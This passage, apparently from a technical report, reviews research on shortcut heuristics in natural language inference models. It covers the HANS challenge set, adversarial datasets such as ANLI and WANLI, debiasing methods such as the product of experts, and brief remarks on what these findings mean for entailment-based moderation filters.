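| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share supporting |
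|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Even the 261 contradicting pairs are weak evidence against the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right and keep the overlap rule by making an exception and answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. The rule and its exception together would give the right answer for up to 2,291 of the 2,419 pairs, or 95%. But the exception is another shortcut, and a model using it would wrongly label "The doctor who did not vote resigned" and "The doctor resigned" as a contradiction.

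The other 128 pairs include some real counterexamples. For instance, "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" doesn't entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". McCoy and colleagues think such pairs are too rare to discourage a model from learning the heuristics. That seems likely, since the training set has nearly 400,000 pairs.

They also expect the same imbalance in any dataset with hypotheses written by crowd workers. This is plausible because a worker who needs a true sentence can trim the premise, whereas a false or neutral sentence usually needs a new word.

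Pairs with complete overlap make up only 0.6% of MultiNLI's training data, so models probably learn the rule partly from pairs that share most of their words. Partial overlap can be quite informative about the label. *SEA-NLI* tests a baseline that guesses entailment for the pairs with the most overlap, contradiction for those in the middle and neutral for those with the least. Before filtering, this baseline had an F1 score of 57.0%, well above chance. Filtering lowered the score to 39.7% on the hard part of the dataset, but only to 54.1% on the normal part.

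### The HANS challenge set

McCoy and colleagues built a test set named HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether models use the heuristics. For each one, they wrote five sentence templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Software filled in each template 1,000 times with different words, which made 30,000 pairs, half of them entailed.

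The test pairs are designed so that a wrong answer would suggest that the model used the heuristic. The nouns are mostly people, such as doctors and senators, who could plausibly do any of the actions to each other, so a model can't reject a hypothesis for being absurd. Verbs appear only in constructions that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data. A pair that tests a broad heuristic never fits a narrower one, so in the lexical overlap pairs the hypothesis always reorders the premise's words or skips some of them.

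HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in these sentences. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. McCoy and colleagues counted a model's answer of either neutral or contradiction as non-entailment.

They tested four models trained on MultiNLI: DAM, ESIM, SPINN and BERT. DAM ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN also receives a diagram of each sentence's grammar. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

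| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models answered entailment almost every time, so they were nearly perfect on examples where that was correct and nearly always wrong on the rest. Averaging hides this pattern. BERT's mean over the six categories is 55%, which looks like guessing. Later papers often report only the overall figure, so a HANS score near 50% may reflect this pattern rather than guessing.

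BERT's few successes were uneven. Half the time, it recognised that sentences like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" don't entail "The senators ran". But it never recognised that they don't entail "The professors recommended the doctor" either. It also scored 0% on the simplest template, which swaps subject and object, as in the example with the doctors and the lawyer.

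People can label HANS accurately, even though it includes odd sentences such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker". Three linguists averaged 97%. Workers on Mechanical Turk got only 76% right, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions. But the workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and on the rest (77%), so they weren't following the heuristics. The oddness matters more when asking how often the heuristics cause errors on ordinary text. HANS can't be used to estimate this, because sentences that reuse all of another sentence's words in a misleading way are rare in ordinary text.

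### Equal accuracy, different rules

A single training run can give a misleading picture of how much a type of model relies on word overlap. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

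| Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| Not entailed: overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| Not entailed: subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| Not entailed: constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |

The last row covers one of the five templates included in the second row. The runs are almost indistinguishable on MultiNLI, where any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. But when the two sentences differed only by a swap of subject and object, some runs never labeled the pair correctly as non-entailment, while others did so in about two thirds of cases. An NLI model downloaded for use in a filter is one such run, and its MultiNLI score doesn't show how heavily it relies on word overlap.

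McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to training, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce errors and can settle at any of many points where no small change helps. If a rule based on grammar and a rule based on overlap do about equally well on MultiNLI, accidents such as the order of the examples decide which one the model learns. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models that supports this explanation. Grouping the models by their scores on non-entailed overlap pairs gave nearly the same groups as grouping them by whether a low-error path connects their weights. The better and worse runs therefore seem to have settled in separate regions of weight space.

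This evidence also helps show whether the heuristics come from the data or from the models. The first HANS paper attributed them mostly to the data. Other tests had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so it presumably had the grammatical knowledge it needed, and adding counterexamples to the training data largely fixed the problem. SPINN's slightly better results on two of the heuristics suggest that the type of model also makes some difference. Chance is a third factor, because the 100 runs used the same data and the same type of model but produced very different rules. However, no run got more than 14% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs, which suggests that MultiNLI pushes models strongly towards the subsequence heuristic and leaves more room for chance in how they treat word order.

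### Small encoders in 2025 and 2026

Most entailment filters run on small encoders such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The newer models do better on HANS than BERT does but still make many errors.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI three times each. On HANS, BERT averaged 52.4% and RoBERTa 74.5%. Half of the HANS pairs are entailed, and BERT gets nearly all of those right. If RoBERTa does too, its accuracy on the misleading, non-entailed pairs is only about 49%, though that is still much better than BERT's.

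Ravuru and Srivastava also tested directly whether the models use overlap. They had GPT-4o rewrite MultiNLI pairs to remove a given pattern, such as the two sentences sharing more than half of their words, without changing the correct label. A second language model checked the label. The researchers then measured how much the rewriting lowered the classifier's probability for the label that the pattern favours. Three patterns that pushed BERT towards contradiction had no reliable effect on RoBERTa, but removing any of three overlap patterns made both models less inclined to answer entailment. RoBERTa therefore still used overlap, so the paper's remark that stronger pretraining "defeats" lexical-overlap heuristics is too strong.

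The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A rewrite often removed several patterns at once and could change the sentence in other ways, so the measured shift is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern. A human reviewer checked 50 rewritten NLI pairs and found that 45 had clearly kept their label.

*Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (Popovič and Färber, 2025) reports that the large version of DeBERTa, trained on ANLI, scored 79.1% on HANS. By the same arithmetic as for RoBERTa, it got at least 58% of the non-entailed pairs right. People wrote ANLI's hypotheses to fool NLI models, so the result may not hold for a DeBERTa trained on MultiNLI.

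Popovič and Färber also built versions of DeBERTa that mark the evidence for their answers. One version labels each word of the premise as supporting the hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither, and derives its answer from those labels. It scored 65.8% on ANLI, close to the ordinary model's 68.1%, but only 33.0% on HANS. A version that classifies whole sentences scored 67.9% on ANLI and 83.1% on HANS. Popovič and Färber attribute the low HANS score to shallow heuristics. Word overlap can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always answered entailment would score 50%. To score 33.0%, the word-by-word version must also have labelled at least a third of the entailed pairs as not entailed.

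The model in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) is closer than these models to what a filter would use. It is one of Laurer's zero-shot classifiers, made by training DeBERTa-v3-large on a mixture of NLI and topic-classification data. The paper warns that bias from the pre-training text carries over into the classifier's decisions, but it tests the classifier on medical abstracts and doesn't test the effect of word overlap. The topic data might weaken the overlap heuristic, since a label such as "cardiology" need not appear in the text it describes, or strengthen it, since a text about cardiology often does contain the word.

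Replacing the words with a representation of their meaning doesn't necessarily stop a model from mistaking overlap for entailment. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes models trained on MultiNLI with graphs of who did what to whom in place of the sentences. On HANS, these models favoured entailment even more than models trained on text. The paper suggests that they had learned to match the graphs' variables. The graphs for "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" share most of their variables, although the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

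### Large language models

The evidence on large language models is thinner, and much of it is about old or very small ones. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The models did poorly on HANS when the prompt contained no worked examples, and much better with a few. Larger models did better than smaller ones. The same was true of MultiNLI and SNLI, so the poor results without examples probably reflect general difficulty with the task more than a specific weakness for word overlap. Madaan and colleagues found almost no HANS pairs in the training text they checked, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the improvement.

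*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, one of Google's smallest models, scores only 52.3% on HANS. Amplifying some of its attention heads (the components that pass information between words) by half raised the score to 54.9%. The chosen heads help link words that are far apart in a sentence. The gain is too small to be useful in practice, but it hints that the model encodes some grammatical information that it doesn't fully use for inference.

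Newer and larger models are much better at inference. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on new pairs based on Wikipedia text from September 2026 onwards. On the pairs written without the best-known hypothesis cues, all eight got between 93% and 98% right. These pairs weren't designed to mislead a model that relies on word overlap, so the high scores don't show that the models ignore overlap.

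In another experiment, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled the words of both sentences in each MultiNLI pair and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived. Guessing among three labels gives about 33% accuracy, so a model that falls from 90% to about 62% has kept half its advantage. Four open models kept between 32% and 52%. A model that had to know who did what to whom should lose more than that, but this doesn't prove that the models rely on word overlap, because cues in the hypothesis also survive shuffling and a short jumbled sentence is often easy to put back in order. Some of the commercially hosted models didn't seem to rely on hypothesis cues in MultiNLI, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest overlap as one possible reason these models still did well on altered text.

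*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large models tended to do worse on NLI pairs with metaphors when the two sentences had less wording in common. The paper concludes that high overlap may explain the models' strong results on metaphor. But the pairs with less overlap also tended to have longer sentences, which can be harder for other reasons. The measure of overlap also depends on length, because it counts the edits needed to turn one sentence into the other.

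Large language models also have a shortcut that doesn't depend on the premise. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) calls it attestation bias, a tendency to answer entailment when the model already labels the hypothesis true. Researchers first asked each model whether the hypothesis was true on its own, then replaced the premise with a random one so that entailment was no longer the right answer. For example, the premise might be "A bus stopped at the corner" and the hypothesis "Paris is in France". The models still answered entailment more often for hypotheses they had labeled true.

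Attestation bias has a similar effect to the hypothesis-only cues but a different cause. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the bias comes from facts a model learns in pre-training, not from artifacts in an NLI dataset. Cleaning the dataset therefore wouldn't remove it.

More recent models also answer from knowledge learned in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave six of them yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical collection that supplies a passage of evidence with each question. With the passages removed, the models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over guessing, compared with 26% to 51% on MultiNLI when given only the hypothesis. The wording of the BioASQ questions doesn't reveal the answers, since a simple classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer. There was also no sign that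 the models had memorised the collection, so the most likely explanation is that they had already learned the biology in training.

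## Adversarial NLI and other data written to fool a model

If a model relies on shortcuts, someone who can see its answers should be able to write hypotheses that it gets wrong, and training on those hypotheses might make it rely on the shortcuts less. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset collected this way over three rounds. The dataset, usually known as ANLI, is now often included in the training data for the small encoders behind entailment filters.

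### Three rounds of writing

Each round followed the same steps.

1. A writer on Mechanical Turk saw a premise of several sentences and a target label, such as contradiction.
2. The writer composed a hypothesis that deserved that label but that the current model might get wrong. The model judged it at once, and the writer saw the probability it gave each label.
3. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in the later ones. If it was wrong, the writer explained what might have fooled it.
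4. Two other people labelled each pair that had fooled the model, and a third broke ties. Writers earned a bonus for every pair that passed this check.
5. The researchers set some of the checked pairs aside for testing. They added the rest to the training data, along with the hypotheses that had failed to fool the model, and trained a stronger model for the next round.

One premise in the third round was a news report about a motorcyclist who hit a lamppost. The writer's hypothesis was "The Lamppost was stationary", which any reader would accept, but the model labeled it neutral.

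| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT-Large | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
| Source of premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides |
| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
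| Hypotheses that fooled the target and passed the check | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Target's accuracy on the test pairs | 0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| Accuracy of RoBERTa trained on all the data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

BERT scored zero on the first test set because the set was built only from examples it got wrong. In the later rounds, each attempt was tested on one of several RoBERTa models, picked at random, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single training run. These models still scored well below the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests that the writers had found weaknesses common to RoBERTa models. Fooling the models did become harder, as the average number of attempts rose from 3.4 in the first round to 6.4 in the later ones.

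Adding ANLI to the older training datasets didn't lower RoBERTa's accuracy on those datasets. The model got 92.6% on SNLI and 91.0% on MultiNLI, practically the same as without ANLI.

### How many label cues remained

Nie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy shows how well the method removed cues that reveal the label. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the MultiNLI scores are for the matched set.

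| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI, hypotheses only | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| ANLI, hypotheses only | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 47.0 | 51.9 |
| SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI, hypotheses only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI, both sentences | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

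The cues that a model learns from SNLI and MultiNLI don't help it on ANLI's test sets, where the model in the first row does no better than chance. But ANLI has cues of its own. Nie and colleagues describe the hypothesis-only models trained on it as slightly above chance, which understates the result for round 1, where the model gets half the labels right. After the same correction for lucky guesses as before, the model in the third row identified about 57% of SNLI's labels from the hypothesis, 40% of MultiNLI's, 25% of round 1's and 14% of round 3's. The method therefore weakened the cues considerably but did not eliminate them.

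ANLI's training data, which a filter's encoder learns from, probably contains more artifacts than its test data. A model trained only on ANLI's hypotheses scored 51.9% on MultiNLI without seeing the premises, so the two datasets must share many cues. The training data is probably worse because it includes the hypotheses that didn't fool the target model, over 80% of the total, whereas the test sets contain only those that did.

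In rounds 2 and 3, adding the premise raised RoBERTa's accuracy by only 2.6 and 1.6 percentage points. Nie and colleagues conclude that these test sets are too hard for the model to do much better than it can from the hypothesis alone. The gain is small partly because they chose only pairs that other RoBERTa models had misjudged.

They also ran RoBERTa on a set of stress tests, sentence pairs that another group had built by rule to expose particular weaknesses. Adding ANLI to the training data raised the score on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% and on antonyms from 81.6% to 85.9%. It barely changed the scores on negation (from 61.9% to 62.2%) and word overlap (from 67.9% to 67.4%). The paper lists all four among the tests for which ANLI seems particularly useful, but its figures don't support this for negation and word overlap, the two best-known shortcuts.

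### Examples written by a model and checked by people

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used a four-stage procedure in which a language model did most of the writing and people still judged the examples. They reasoned that crowd workers are good at writing correct examples but poor at writing varied ones, and that a language model can copy an unusual pattern without understanding it.

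They first trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI and selected the quarter of the examples on which its confidence in the right answer varied most during training. Such examples tend to contain fewer cues. For each one, they found four others with the same label that the model represented similarly, and these usually needed the same kind of reasoning.

Next, they showed each group of five to a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and had it write new examples in the same pattern. In one MultiNLI pair, a 5% chance that a part has no defects entails a 95% chance that it has one. Given the group containing that pair, GPT-3 wrote the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

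The third stage kept the half of the new examples that seemed most useful for training. These examples had no confirmed labels yet, so Liu and colleagues measured how much the RoBERTa model's answers had changed between passes through its training data:

$$\sigma(x)=\max_y\ \mathrm{sd}_e\big(p_e(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $p_e(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model assigned to label $y$ for the pair $x$ after pass $e$, and sd is the standard deviation over the passes. If the probability of entailment was 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 after three passes, the standard deviation is 0.21, and the pair is a good candidate. If the probabilities were 0.95, 0.97 and 0.96, the standard deviation is 0.01, so the model had little left to learn from the pair.

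Finally, two crowd workers labelled each remaining pair and could revise or discard it. Only 3.5% of the final 107,885 examples contain revisions. The low rate was deliberate, because workers given more freedom to revise in the pilot studies had often reintroduced the old artifacts.

Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on WANLI and on several alternative training sets, then tested the resulting models on eight other datasets. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

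| Test set | MultiNLI | MultiNLI and ANLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics (hand-picked linguistic problems) | 68.5 | 66.8 | 72.7 |
| HANS (misleading word overlap) | 78.1 | 77.9 | 89.3 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 52.7 | 62.4 | 81.4 |
| Winograd NLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 56.1 | 57.1 | 67.3 |
| NQ-NLI (questions and answers turned into statements) | 62.3 | 62.8 | 64.2 |
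| ANLI | 32.4 | 53.8 | 41.1 |
| FEVER (claims and evidence) | 68.3 | 72.3 | 70.1 |
| BIG-Bench (four small entailment tasks) | 64.7 | 71.1 | 85.2 |

Training on WANLI gave better results than training on MultiNLI on all eight test sets, with about a quarter of the data. Adding ANLI to the MultiNLI training data gave better results than WANLI on ANLI itself, as expected, and on FEVER, which, like much of ANLI, is based on Wikipedia.

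The HANS scores are the most relevant to word overlap. The WANLI model must have got at least 79% of the misleading pairs right, even if it made no errors on the rest. The equivalent minimum for the MultiNLI model is 56%, and adding ANLI didn't improve it. Adding MultiNLI to WANLI lowered the HANS score from 89.3% to 82.0%, so good examples evidently don't cancel out a much larger number of easy ones.

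WANLI has artifacts too. After Liu and colleagues balanced the labels, a simple hypothesis-only classifier got 41.6% right, compared with 49.6% on a MultiNLI sample of the same size. "No" and "not" still predict the label, and so do some odd words, such as "second" and "was". A classifier given only the premise got 42.9%. This can't happen in MultiNLI, where every premise appears with all three labels. Premise cues are worrying for a filter, because the premise is the text it classifies.

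The balance of labels could also affect a filter. GPT-3 was bad at writing contradictions, and WANLI's training set has 38,511 entailed pairs but only 15,397 contradictory ones. Without other evidence, a model trained on it should assign entailment about 2.5 times the probability of contradiction. That is a margin of about 0.9, enough to cross a threshold of 0.5.

### Does a model's list of errors make a good test?

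In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to test sets made of examples that a particular model got wrong. A new model can score higher on such a set because it makes different errors, even if it is no better overall. Suppose models A and B each get 90% of ordinary examples right, and their errors are unrelated. On a test made of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 90%.

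RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on MultiNLI, 91% to 86%. But on ANLI's round 3 test, which consists of RoBERTa's errors, the target RoBERTa models got 20.4%, while BERT, trained on the same two earlier rounds, got 33.4%. BERT's score was no better than chance, so it had made different errors rather than solved the problems RoBERTa got wrong.

Bowman and Dahl also point out that the test leaves out anything the target model already does well. If the model never misreads a passive sentence, the test will contain few passive sentences, and a later model that does misread them will lose few marks. They prefer ordinary test sets that are harder, larger and better checked.

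Liu and colleagues add that writers trying to beat a model may stray from the task. Nie and colleagues found that about 58% of a sample of ANLI's test-quality pairs needed outside knowledge, such as "You can't reach the sea directly from Rwanda". Whether needing such knowledge is a fault depends on the dataset's purpose. Ordinary readers use such facts all the time, but a test that depends on them partly measures a model's knowledge.

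Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), several of whom had worked on ANLI, defend the method in *Dynabench* but accept much of the criticism. They propose using several different kinds of model as targets, testing on every earlier round and on good ordinary datasets, and training on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary data. They began a fourth round of NLI collection with two types of model as targets. They admit that none of this can guarantee a fair test of future models.

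Their positive argument is that worst-case performance matters more than average performance when people put a model into a critical system. This is convincing for safety filters, because attackers look for inputs the filter gets wrong rather than sending it a representative sample. Bowman and Dahl are right that ANLI scores are a poor way to rank models, but their argument doesn't show that ANLI is bad training data.

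The advice to mix the data also has some support. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on SNLI and then on ANLI, using graphs of facts in place of the sentences. Its SNLI accuracy fell from 89.2% to 78.2% after the second stage, but only to 88.7% when that stage included SNLI examples.

### Recent scores and the quality of the labels

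ANLI remained difficult for language models for several years. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that all the smaller versions scored at chance and only the largest made some progress on round 3. In 2024, the best model that Madaan and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, still scored below 70% on that round.

Small models have improved since then. Boufouss and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, one of Alibaba's smallest models, on the ordinary text of ANLI and got 70.4%, 57.2% and 55.3% on the three rounds. RoBERTa's published score is higher on round 1 and lower on the other two, as one would expect if the later rounds are especially hard for RoBERTa. *Pushing the boundary on NLI* (2025) reports that models with 7 billion parameters or more, trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, do better on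 adversarial NLI than earlier small models did.

Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six open models on round 3 without further training. Google's Gemma 3 27B did best, with an F1 score of 60.0% when the prompt contained no examples and 66.8% with 24. The three smallest models scored between 50% and 53%. These scores are slightly inflated because they are the best results from several prompt designs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report an average of 77.9% over the three rounds for one of their language models, compared with 56.1% for the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues released.

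The strongest systems of late 2026 may do much better, but AI companies rarely publish NLI scores. Madaan and colleagues found only one major model release that included any, GPT-3's.

It is also unclear how high a perfect reader would score. The people who checked ANLI agreed with the writer's label 84% to 86% of the time, about the same as for SNLI and MultiNLI. An expert who reviewed 500 pairs from each round considered only 3% or 4% ambiguous or debatable. But some labels have become wrong over time. One premise describes a 2004 film that remakes a 1978 film of the same name, and the hypothesis is that the film "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The label is entailment, which was correct in 2019 but no longer is.

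Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, annotated all three development sets by hand with the kinds of inference each label depends on. Their aim was to explain models' errors, not to collect new labels. For MultiNLI, Madaan and colleagues examined 40 pairs on which Llama 405B's answer had been marked wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. They could compare the model's answers with ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labelled each pair, but ChaosNLI doesn't cover ANLI. A similar collection for ANLI would show how many of the models' remaining errors are real mistakes.

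### What ANLI training implies for a filter

Developers often train an encoder on MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI together. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), for example, starts from a version of DeBERTa-v3-base trained this way. Such an encoder has probably had useful training on long premises, numbers and antonyms, but there are several reasons to doubt that it has also unlearned the shortcuts.

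ANLI makes up only about a fifth of the mixture, and most of its training hypotheses didn't fool a model. Those that did make up at most about 4% of the mixture. In tests of RoBERTa, adding ANLI barely changed scores on negation and word overlap, which is consistent with that small share. DeBERTa might respond differently, but the dataset names on a model card aren't evidence that it does.

ANLI also trains models against a different kind of attack from the one a filter faces. Its writers received a fixed premise and invented the hypothesis, whereas a filter's operator fixes the hypothesis and the attacker writes the premise. A model that has learned to resist cleverly worded hypotheses may not resist cleverly worded premises. Kiela and colleagues describe a project closer to a filter's situation. Over four rounds, trained analysts wrote hateful and harmless messages to fool a hate speech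 classifier, which the researchers retrained after each round. The final version scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. However, that classifier judged messages directly, without a hypothesis.

A higher ANLI score may not improve the filter's decisions. The model answered neutral on the lamppost pair when the right answer was entailment. A model that distinguished neutral from entailment more reliably would score higher on ANLI, but a filter that uses only the margin discards the neutral score and might gain little.

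A model's score on one NLI dataset can be a poor guide to its score on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a language model trained on 32 SNLI examples got 82.9% on SNLI and 71.9% on MultiNLI, but 57.1% on HANS and 50.2% on ANLI, where guessing would give 50%. Message moderation differs more from these datasets than they differ from each other, so comparing encoders inside a working filter, as SONAR's developers did, is more informative than comparing their ANLI scores.

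## Training methods that discount the shortcuts

New datasets are expensive to collect, and both ANLI and WANLI still contain artifacts. Many researchers have instead kept datasets such as MultiNLI and changed how models learn from them. Some methods reduce the influence of examples that a model can solve with a shortcut, and others add examples where the shortcut fails.

Methods of the first kind usually need a shortcut-only model, which predicts the label from only the features behind the shortcut. A hypothesis-only model works for cues in the hypothesis. For word overlap, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built a simple classifier from features such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise.

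### Reweighting the examples

Let $y_i$ be the right label for example $i$, and let $b_i(y_i)$ and $p_i(y_i)$ be the probabilities that the shortcut-only model and the main model give it. Ordinary training minimises $-\log p_i(y_i)$, summed over the examples. Reweighting multiplies each term by one minus the shortcut-only model's probability:

$$L_i=-\bigl(1-b_i(y_i)\bigr)\log p_i(y_i)$$

An example gets 10% of its usual weight if the shortcut-only model assigns the right label a probability of 0.9, and 95% if that probability is 0.05.

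Deleting an example is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The drastic deletion in *HypoNLI*, which left 4% of SNLI, did a lot of damage, but Liu and colleagues also tried a milder version, removing only examples with a phrase that points to one label more than 80% of the time. This left about two thirds of the data. ESIM's accuracy on their hard examples rose from 68.2% to 70.9%, while its overall accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.2%.

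Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, used the weight $1/P(y\mid h)$, where $P(y\mid h)$ is the probability of the right label given only the hypothesis. They proved that, under certain assumptions about how the artifacts arose, this has the same effect as training on data with the cues balanced across the labels. In practice the weight is fragile, because an estimate of 0.01 instead of 0.02 doubles it from 50 to 100. They therefore added a smoothing term $\varepsilon$:

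$$w=\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)P(y\mid h)+\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, no weight can exceed 10. At that setting, DIIN trained on SNLI improved from 73.8% to 76.0% on hard examples but dropped from 87.0% to 83.6% on the full test set. It gained only one or two points on SICK and JOCI, where people judged existing sentence pairs.

Reweighting by $1-b_i(y_i)$ does little when a shortcut rules out a wrong label without identifying the right one. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding a digit to each MultiNLI hypothesis. The digit corresponded to a wrong label 97% of the time. The shortcut-only model then gave the right label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal. When the digits in the test data were random, reweighting raised accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.4%. A product of experts reached 77.3%, close to the 78.9% of a model trained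 with random digits.

### The product of experts

In Clark and colleagues' version, the product of experts works as follows.

1. Train the shortcut-only model, then freeze it.
2. For each training example, multiply the two models' probabilities label by label, and rescale the results so that they add up to one.
3. Calculate the loss from these combined probabilities, and adjust only the main model.
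4. After training, discard the shortcut-only model and use the main model alone.

The combined probability of label $c$, and the loss, are

$$\hat p_i(c)=\frac{p_i(c)\,b_i(c)}{\sum_k p_i(k)\,b_i(k)},\qquad L_i=-\log \hat p_i(y_i)$$

Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is swimming", and the shortcut-only model has learned to associate "nobody" with contradiction. Whatever the premise, it gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The main model so far gives the right label 0.40 and the others 0.30 each.

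If the premise is "A boy swims in a large pool", the right label is contradiction. The products are 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 for contradiction and 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 for each of the other two labels. The three products sum to 0.39, so the combined probability of contradiction is 0.36/0.39, or 0.92. Training raises the right label's raw score in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.08 here and would be 0.60 in ordinary training.

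If the premise is "The pool is closed and empty", the right label is entailment. The products are 0.02 for entailment, 0.015 for neutral and 0.27 for contradiction, so the combined probability of entailment is 0.07 and the signal is 0.93.

| Training method | Signal when the shortcut is right | Signal when the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reweighting | 0.06 | 0.57 |
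| Product of experts | 0.08 | 0.93 |

With both methods, the main model learns almost nothing from the example that the shortcut solves. The product of experts also strengthens the training signal from the example that the shortcut gets wrong, because the main model has to outweigh a confident wrong answer. When the shortcut-only model gives every label a probability of one third, training proceeds as it would without the product.

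The theory behind the product assumes that, once the label is known, the shortcut's features carry no information about the rest of the example. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by adding a second marker that showed when a digit in the hypothesis was random. In those cases the main model learned to cancel out the shortcut-only model, and gave the label named by the digit a probability of 22.5% on average instead of 33%. To fix this, they let the main model learn how much weight to give the shortcut-only model on each example. On some tasks it learned a weight of zero, which restored ordinary training, so they added a penalty to discourage this.

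The table gives their accuracy results, in percent, for BERT trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS. The HANS columns for entailed and non-entailed pairs give averages over the three heuristics.

| Training method | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 98.4 | 26.4 | 62.4 |
| Reweighting | 83.5 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 69.2 |
| Product of experts | 83.0 | 64.7 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
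| Learned trust, with penalty | 84.0 | 96.1 | 36.2 | 66.2 |

The product of experts gained 45 points on the non-entailed pairs but lost 34 on the entailed ones. Much of the improvement therefore comes from predicting entailment less often whenever the words overlap, and only part comes from better distinguishing the two kinds of pair. An operator who used such a model in a filter would probably need to choose a new threshold. The results in the last row are slightly inflated because Clark and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength on the test set.

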